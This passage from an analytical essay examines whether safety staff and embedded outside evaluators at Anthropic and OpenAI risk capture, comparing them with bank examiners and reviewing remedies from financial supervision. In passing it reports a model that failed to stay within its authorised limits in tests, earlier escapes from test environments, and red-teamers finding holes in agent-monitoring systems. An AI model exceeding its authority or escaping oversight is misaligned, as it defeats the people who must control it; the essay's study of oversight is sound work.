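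Karnofsky's account is valuable because he was there and because it is unflattering to the company. But it also supported the change he was arguing for, and he does not mention friendship, status or group loyalty. He attributes the pressure to the damage that a pause would do to Anthropic, with little benefit to anyone else. Concern for the company's survival is enough to explain what he describes, without cultural capture.

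The new policy makes an unwelcome conclusion less disruptive, which should make it easier to reach one honestly. It may also make the conclusion matter less. Williams and Freund expect that a report calling the risk unacceptable but still justifying the release would cause much less alarm than a pause.

Anthropic had already relaxed a requirement at a convenient moment. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* (2025) that the company had quietly narrowed its security standard about a week before announcing that the standard was in force. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic called the change minor. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that the stricter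 reading was unrealistic in the time available. The change is consistent with a company adjusting its rules to meet a deadline. We can't say whether it is consistent with safety staff having been captured, because we don't know who objected, or whether anyone did.

Habryka describes another security dispute that fits Kwak's theory more closely. Anthropic employees told him that the company was aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not achieve this. He thought such protection was plainly impossible without drastic measures. He says that nearly all of them dismissed his doubts, and that many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, because Habryka had no professional experience in the field. Karnofsky now writes that he sees no plausible way to achieve such protection in the likely time available without a pause or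 something close to one. He also quotes the think tank RAND, which reported that the highest level of security is "currently not possible".

If Habryka remembers these conversations correctly, a group of insiders shared a reassuring belief about their employer, defended it by pointing to a colleague's standing, and turned out to be wrong. Status explains this better than money does, though it is usually reasonable to trust an expert over an amateur. The account suggests misplaced deference on one question, but it comes from one side of an argument, and Habryka doesn't say how many of the employees worked on safety.

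### What outsiders made of the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, also came to accept Anthropic's new policy. They write that their first reaction was "rather negative", but after studying the policy more closely, they decided that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They reached much the same conclusion as Karnofsky without working for Anthropic, so an employee who reached it need not have been captured.

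They still criticised things that Karnofsky was inclined to defend. They thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that it would be "grading its own homework" for some time. They also thought it should push harder for regulation, since it said that no company could solve the problem alone. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, which may be where an employer's influence is hardest to notice.

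The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on and left only statements of intent. But he preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later, and he knew of almost nobody who wanted the company to pause just because it had once said it would. Insiders and outsiders therefore disagreed less about whether Anthropic should keep the pledge than about whether it should have let people rely on it.

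Some outsiders had predicted the outcome. Before the change, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called the company's presentation of its policy misleading and doubted that the company would pause until it had sufficient safeguards. Other critics' claims of foresight are harder to check. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, said he had been right to call the policy empty, a reader searched for a published prediction and could not find one. Another reader remembered him making such predictions to a room of 30 or more people in 2024. Critics, like company staff, can misremember how much they knew in advance.

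One critic of the new policy said that people had made career decisions because of the old one. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. If some safety staff did join because of the pledge, its removal gave them a reason to leave or object, and staying would be informative. They might have been persuaded by the arguments, or they might have liked the job too much to give it up. Nobody seems to have counted these people or asked them what they did.

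### Letters that everyone had a reason to sign

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal and said he regretted it.

The letter is almost useless for judging whether the staff were captured, because they could have signed for other reasons. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman and their colleagues, or out of self-interest, since employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Others may have signed because the company seemed about to collapse and the board had given little explanation for what it had done. Once most people had signed, anyone who hadn't was conspicuous.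 An anonymous vote, with the results broken down by how many shares people held, would have been much better evidence.

The case of Jan Leike, one of Altman's supporters, makes it even harder to infer an outlook from a signature. Leike and Sutskever together led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems. Leike publicly called on the board to resign, but six months later he left OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Evidently he either supported the company in the crisis without accepting its priorities or changed his mind about them soon afterwards.

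The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had more than 1,100 signatures from employees at its launch. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it, so the signatures are weak evidence of a revolt. An employee who signs something her employer supports takes little risk and reveals little about whether she would oppose her employer. She could also want the whole industry to slow down while sharing her employer's belief that the company should not slow down alone. The letter may still have mattered if pressure from staff led the companies to endorse it. Showing that would require evidence of who first proposed the letter and whether employees signed before they knew their company would agree.

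### People who objected or left

A smaller letter from June 2024 is better evidence of disagreement. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees signed it. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from warning the public about risks, and asked the companies to protect people who spoke up. The four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously.

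They disagreed with their employer on an important question but stayed anonymous because they thought it unsafe to use their own names. This matters for the theory because colleagues who judged staff opinion by what people said openly would have thought the company more united than it was. But we can't infer from 13 people how common such hidden disagreement was, and those who had already left had less to fear.

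One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he did not know that when he refused. His decision is strong evidence that money had not captured him, and fairly strong evidence that two years at the company had not made him share its outlook.

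Anthropic had similar departures in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigned and wrote in a public letter about how hard he had found it to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he left before his equity had vested, and the company listed its shares about ten weeks later.

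Coxon's resignation puts him at odds with Anthropic, because the company's answer to the danger is that careful people should stay and build the technology. His warning alone would not, since Anthropic itself tells investors that catastrophe is possible. He and Sharma clearly did not become comfortable with the company's course by working there. Their cases cannot show how Anthropic affected those who stayed, and newspapers, which report resignations that come with warnings, do not report when a researcher gradually stops worrying.

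All these departures fit attrition better than conversion. If the remaining staff agree more as a result, nobody need have changed their mind.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Someone ran those tests and reported a bad result, and the company acted on it, which is good evidence against any claim that safety work at OpenAI can no longer produce unwelcome findings.

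The decision is weaker evidence about what the staff believed, because the reports do not establish whether safety researchers had to argue for it or OpenAI's leaders wanted it just as much. After the summer's escapes from test environments, releasing a model with a related fault could have been disastrous for the business, so a company concerned only with its own interests might well have done the same.

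The decision also fits the theory if social pressure matters most when a result is ambiguous, since evidence that a model repeatedly exceeds its authority is fairly clear. A harder test would be a release that staff had delayed because of a result that could reasonably be interpreted either way. Such delays may happen regularly, but companies have little reason to announce them.

### Whether companies change the people who join

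Where better data on influence are missing, critics of the AI companies often offer testimony. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that working long hours among similarly paid colleagues at a for-profit company makes it harder to think clearly about safety. His example was a researcher who offered to read his work and never found the time. This shows that she was busy, which can limit the criticism a person hears, but not that her views had changed. Joe Rogero, who advises engineers against working at frontier AI companies, makes the broader claim that pressure inside them can distort what employees think as well as what they do, so anyone hoping to steer a company from within must first avoid being captured by it.

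Ellen also complained about 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advertised jobs at the companies. It replied that working at them could be the best step for some people, even outside safety teams. Another reader argued that staff could influence their employer, because an organisation's members tend to converge on shared beliefs and colleagues who keep warning about danger will make the whole company more worried. Influence in either direction is plausible. If staff and leaders came to think more alike over several years, it would matter whose views had changed.

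The companies' social ties also reach people who do not work for them. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic wants impartial outsiders to review its risk reports, but many of its employees belong to the same social world as the possible reviewers and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. This is unusually direct confirmation that two of the conditions for capture, relationships and money, are present. It is not evidence that any reviewer has given a biased opinion.

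Carlsmith took the critics' argument seriously before he joined Anthropic. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they readily absorb the opinions around them, and said the company could be an echo chamber. He hoped that having already published his main views would help, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. He negotiated the right to publish without its approval, except on his own work there, and said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He admitted that informal pressure could affect what he said even if the formal rules did not.

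One reader of Carlsmith's essay found it such a good case against working at Anthropic that his decision to join made no sense. Another thought that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. The second reading is enough to explain his choice, because he said which objections he accepted and why he thought the work was worth doing anyway. Working at Anthropic cannot have caused the decision, since he made it before he started, but his future salary and shares could already have influenced it.

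A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith had said in the essay that he would try to live so that he was free to resign and could bear a fall in the shares' value. He accepted that some risk of distortion would remain.

Jay Bailey, a safety researcher, tried something stricter when he was considering a job at Google DeepMind. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, he describes promising himself and several people close to him to give away any salary from a frontier AI company beyond what a less lucrative job would pay. He saw the promise as a precaution he didn't really need, but the job almost immediately became much less attractive to him, even though he had no offer and already lived well below his means.

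This is one person's report, and another reader suggested that Bailey might have been reacting to the unpleasant thought of giving away a lot of money. Even so, Bailey compared his feelings before and after changing a single incentive, which almost nobody else in this debate has done. The result suggests that the job appealed to him more because of pay than culture. Bailey also feared coming to believe, wrongly, that making AI safe was not so hard, but he had no comparable way to test for that. He says he still cannot feel the money affecting his thinking unless he deliberately makes the comparison.

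## Remedies from bank supervision and their use at AI companies

Supervisors need to be close to a bank to understand it, but Kwak thought this closeness was also how bankers won them over. Stefano Pagliari, who edited the International Centre for Financial Regulation's *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2012), calls this a paradox. He sorts the proposed remedies into those that bring more groups into the process, those that change how an agency hires, funds itself and makes decisions, and those that expose it to more outside scrutiny. Choosing among them requires some idea of how closeness influences supervisors. For example, rotating examiners will break up a friendship between an examiner and a banker, but the next examiner may admire bankers just as much.

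### Loyalty and friendship

When supervisors identify too closely with bankers, an agency can strengthen its staff's professional identity, which seemed to protect the Dutch supervisors, or recruit people who don't already think of bankers as their own kind. Professional standards probably work better when they are specific. In *Biases in supervision*, Jansen and Aelen (2015), two supervisors at De Nederlandsche Bank, cite an experiment in which American military judges relied less on intuition than many other groups of judges, possibly because the military code is extremely detailed. By the same reasoning, a rule that AI evaluators must report every failed run would protect their judgement better than a rule that they must act with integrity.

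The evidence for varied recruitment is weaker. Jansen and Aelen recommend it as a defence against groupthink, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether diversity improves decisions and that too much can make them worse. The kind of diversity also matters, because a team of men and women from several countries may still identify with banks if they all used to work at the same three.

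The usual remedy for friendships between examiners and bank staff is to rotate the examiners. At the OCC, the examiner in charge of a large bank has normally had to leave that post after five years. Since 2005, American law has also barred senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they examined until a year after they leave the agency, but that rule is aimed at material capture.

Some of the best evidence on rotation comes from outside banking. For "Monitoring Global Supply Chains" (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before. Improvements between visits probably don't explain this, because a new auditor should also find fewer violations at a factory that had fixed its faults.

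Rotation may also change behaviour before anyone moves, because people who know that a successor will soon read their files have a reason to leave them in good order. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied Chinese audit partners who had to hand over their clients after a fixed term. Auditors required more corrections to a client's accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year.

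New examiners may have no loyalty to a bank, but they also don't know what their predecessors planned to investigate. The London Whale losses at JPMorgan illustrate the problem. The Fed's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed's team at JPMorgan had lost a good deal of institutional knowledge through staff turnover after the New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011. The team had also failed to carry out planned examinations of the office where the losses arose.

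### Moving the examiners out

Moving examiners to separate premises goes further than rotation because it reduces everyday contact with bank staff for all examiners. In 2013 the OCC asked a team of supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its supervision of large and medium-sized banks. In their report, published that December, they questioned the agency's heavy reliance on examiners who worked permanently inside the largest banks, partly because of the risk of capture.

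The OCC's response in May 2014 included a formal rotation programme and a larger role for its lead experts, who compare how several large banks handle the same risk, but the OCC kept its resident examiners. In January 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still said the OCC could do more about the risk of capture. That finding was about the OCC's policies and procedures, and does not show whether examiners had become less lenient since 2013.

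The Fed instead began in 2010 to coordinate supervision of the largest banks through a committee of officials from Washington and several of its regional banks, which reduced the New York Fed's control over the banks in its own district. Examiners still had desks at the banks, but people who did not work there had more say over their conclusions. This arrangement keeps much of the information that examiners get from working closely with a bank, and it limits how much any one friendship can affect the conclusions. But the committee can judge only what examiners report, so it will not see the questions they decided not to ask.

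Withdrawing local supervisors completely can do harm. In "Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage" (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied what happened after a federal bank regulator closed some of its local offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail. The local supervisors were evidently restraining the banks to some extent, however friendly they had become. If they had been thoroughly captured, removing them should have made little difference or even helped.

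### Dissent by appointment

Rotating examiners and keeping them at a distance from banks do little to reduce the influence of status, since an examiner can be in awe of a banker she has never met. One remedy is to make disagreement somebody's job, because an official who would hesitate to contradict a famous economist on her own account can do so more easily when her role requires it. In "Regulatory Contrarians" (2011), the law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed attaching to an agency a person or body with the independence to criticise it publicly, but without the power to overrule it. Ombudsmen and consumer panels already do something like this.

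In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups thought better when they faced someone who really disagreed with them than when they faced a devil's advocate. People answer a role-player's objections without taking them seriously, and may come away more confident in their first opinion. It is therefore more useful to appoint a contrarian who already believes at least some of the objections she will raise.

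Jansen and Aelen add that an agency must organise dissent at senior level too. They warn of "sunflower management", in which staff align themselves with what they think their superiors want, much as New York Fed staff had described to David Beim. They also suggest a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines, before a decision becomes final, that it has gone badly wrong, and works out why. This makes objecting less awkward because everyone in the room has to do it. Their advice draws on psychological research and their own experience as supervisors, and they report no trial of it at their bank.

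A second remedy for the influence of status is to have outsiders review the evidence. Jansen and Aelen point out that people notice other people's biases more readily than their own. A reviewer can therefore be useful even if she is as biased as the official, as long as her biases are different. A reviewer who admires the same experts as the official will probably defer to them on the same questions.

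### A third party with full access

In 1991, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a remedy for one-sided contact that they called tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a full participant in regulation. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and can take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator.

These rights depend on one another. Without information, a group cannot tell whether a settlement is lenient, and if it learns of a bad settlement afterward, it can only complain. The right to sue reduces what a firm gains by winning over the regulator, because someone else can still act.

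The firm could capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on competition to prevent this. A group that becomes too comfortable with the industry risks losing its place if other groups can compete for it. This works only if someone other than the firm decides who gets the place. A group might also be too zealous and obstruct sensible compromises, and competition could make that worse if members reward the group that sounds toughest.

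### When sympathy is informative

McCarty's point that an agency may learn more from a firm with similar goals can be illustrated with an example based on a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Suppose the level of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The company knows the level, but an independent evaluator must rely on what the company tells her. She wants to respond to the true level, while the company wants her to respond as though it were 10 points lower.

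She knows this, so she can't believe an exact figure. The most the company can credibly tell her is whether the danger is below or above 70. She assumes 35 if she hears "below" and 85 if she hears "above". When the danger is exactly 70, the company would like her to assume 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 70 the danger is on. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 points.

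Now suppose the evaluator is captured and wants whatever the company wants. The company gains nothing by misleading her, so it tells her the exact level, and she responds 10 points too low every time. By the public's standard, she does better than the independent evaluator, unless the company's preferences are too far from the public's. If the company wanted a response 30 points too low, the independent evaluator would not believe anything it told her. She would assume 50 every time, with a typical error of about 29 points, slightly less than the captured evaluator's 30.

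An independent evaluator who can examine the data herself does better than either, because she makes no error of this kind. Sympathy for the company helps only as far as she relies on its word, so the argument for tolerating some capture weakens as her access improves. The example leaves out that she needs employees to explain what the data mean, and they may explain more to someone they like.

Lawrence Baxter, a law professor who also wrote a chapter for Pagliari's volume, asked in the title of a 2011 article whether regulators could channel industry influence "toward the common good". He thought that influence was unavoidable and often useful, so he preferred to direct it and balance it with other interests rather than try to exclude it. Pagliari similarly wants other groups, including some within finance whose interests conflict with the banks', to play a larger part in regulation. This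 is sensible where those groups understand the subject. In AI, the people who understand an unreleased model mostly work for the company that built it, so an outside group needs access inside the company before it can be an effective counterweight.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can observe models during training, talk to employees and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to stationing examiners in the largest banks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company admitted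 the comparison was imperfect.

The first six evaluators at Anthropic come from METR and have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory). The terms in the table come from Infobae, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's website and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

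| | Examiner inside a large American bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The agency; the OCC charges fees to all the banks it supervises | METR takes no fee for risk assessment, but companies give it free access to models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Who selects | The agency | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person |
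| What they can see | Whatever the agency can legally demand | Much the same as risk assessment staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What they can publish | Very little, since examination findings are confidential | Risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto; it can redact information in narrow, predefined categories | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
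| In a dispute | The agency can order changes and impose penalties | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report what OpenAI refused |

An embedded evaluator can tell the public a good deal, which a bank examiner usually can't, but has no power to make the company change anything, as an examiner does with a bank. Publication makes capture easier to detect, because other experts can criticise a lenient report, but it also makes the company more anxious about what the evaluator writes. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because of concern for trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

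Postings at OpenAI are short. Transluce's pilot will last six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Six weeks is too short for most friendships and probably too short to understand how a large company makes its decisions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The evaluators will write their first report before the details of that assessment are settled, which is when a wish to be invited back matters most. A longer fixed posting that the company could not cut short would put less pressure on them, even if it gave them more time to make friends.

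Boero reports that the six members of METR's team at Anthropic are walled off from their colleagues at METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but when the evaluators doubt a result, most of the people they can discuss it with are Anthropic employees. The cashiers Mas and Moretti studied adjusted to the colleagues who could see them, and Kwak's theory would predict that the evaluators will adjust to Anthropic's employees in a similar way. METR could reduce the risk by keeping the team large enough for its members to argue with one another, replacing one or two members at a time, and letting a few senior people outside the building see everything the team sees.

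Apollo says its terms with OpenAI bar it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But talking with employees is one of the main advantages of working on site, and if no document confirms an employee's worry, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would at least let employees speak without their managers present.

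Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce likewise calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make models safer, but it provides little independent assurance to the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which bank regulators also use to keep an overseer's job prospects from influencing her work.

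Early results suggest that outsiders with temporary access can find faults. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These findings are some evidence against capture, but a company has good reason to want such vulnerabilities found and fixed, so they don't show how an evaluator would handle a finding that threatened a release.

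### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and calls for them to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill, though it would lose access to that company's models.

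The consulting firm Accenture is further from the standard. Its AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could damage a business relationship that extends well beyond evaluation. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

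There is good experimental evidence that such arrangements matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some measurements. They reported in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013) that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants in this group also reduced their pollution.

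The trial changed several things at once, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeated measurements. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the second technician, who could take another reading at the same chimney. But the auditors came from the same profession and did the same job, and many of them became more honest when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. This suggests addressing how evaluators are paid and selected before addressing their friendships. AI companies could contribute to a common fund, and an independent body could use it to pay evaluators and decide which company each one evaluates. The OCC's fees already work somewhat like this. However, the Office of Thrift Supervision also collected fees from savings banks and still courted them as "customers", because a bank could choose another regulator and take its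 fees with it. A fund for AI evaluation would have to prevent companies from shopping around in the same way.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not go that far. The Associated Press reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says the companies pledged to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, which leaves them free to choose which ones. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can therefore point to a six-week pilot as progress on its promise, and nobody has the authority to rule that it is too short.

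Illinois's SB 315 approaches outside auditing through legislation. A legal duty to have an auditor removes one source of pressure, because a company cannot respond to a bad report by giving up audits. Each auditor would still be under pressure if the company could choose a different one the next year. Financial auditors have worked under a legal duty for decades, and Moore and his colleagues developed the idea of moral seduction to explain how their independence was compromised anyway. A statute or an accord will do little about this problem unless it specifies who appoints the auditor, how long the appointment lasts and on what grounds the company can end it.

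### What could work for a company's own staff

Safety staff cannot have fully separate premises or an employer other than the company they check, but some of the other remedies would still apply to them.

The easiest remedy is probably to decide what a test result will mean before running the test. A team can write down how many failures in a hundred runs will delay the release, and require a second test if the result is just below that number. A researcher who later applies the rule does not have to ask her colleagues to trust her judgement, and it is harder for her to talk herself into a convenient interpretation. The rule will not cover everything, as OpenAI's testers discovered when GPT-4o just felt slightly off to them. The company can also change a rule that becomes expensive to follow, so it should record who made the change and why.

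Companies can rotate reviewers between models without moving anyone out of the firm. A reviewer who did not approve the last model can disagree with that approval without admitting a mistake of her own. As in bank supervision, she will know less than her predecessor, but keeping one member of the old team for a few months would preserve some of what the team knew.

Appointed dissent is easy for a company to adopt, and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team already provides some. Nemeth's experiments suggest that such a team should consist of people who have real doubts. They also suggest that colleagues may discount the team's objections because objecting is its job. Managers could make this less likely by occasionally asking the people who built a model to argue against its release, and by promoting the team's members at the same rate as everyone else.

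Blind review deals with status more directly. A company could remove the names from an analysis before other staff review it, so that they judge a junior researcher's argument and a founder's on equal terms. This will often fail in a small team, where people recognise each other's work. Safety staff at two companies could also review each other's ambiguous results. The reviewers would then have different loyalties, but both companies would have to share information that they normally protect from rivals.

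A stronger profession would help counter capture through identity. Safety researchers could agree on standards for reporting results, form a body to judge complaints about breaches, and defend members who lost their jobs for following the standards. Engineers and accountants have such bodies, with mixed success. To avoid adopting the AI companies' outlook, a new body would need many members from outside them, including people from older fields such as aviation safety who do not see those companies as the top of the profession.

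None of these measures deals with employees' shares. A company could pay its safety reviewers in cash or in a broad market fund, as Jay Bailey in effect tried to do for himself by promising to give away the difference. Many researchers would see this as a pay cut and some would choose other jobs, so the company would have to pay more cash to keep good reviewers.

Embedded evaluators could also test whether these remedies work. Each quarter they could take a random sample of the safety staff's past decisions, read the evidence available at the time without seeing what the staff had decided, and judge each case themselves. If the staff were consistently more lenient, and the gap grew in the weeks before a launch, the company would have reason to suspect that honest disagreement did not fully explain it. The evaluators would have to be fairly new to the company, since people who had worked beside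 the staff for two years might have become more lenient for the same reasons.
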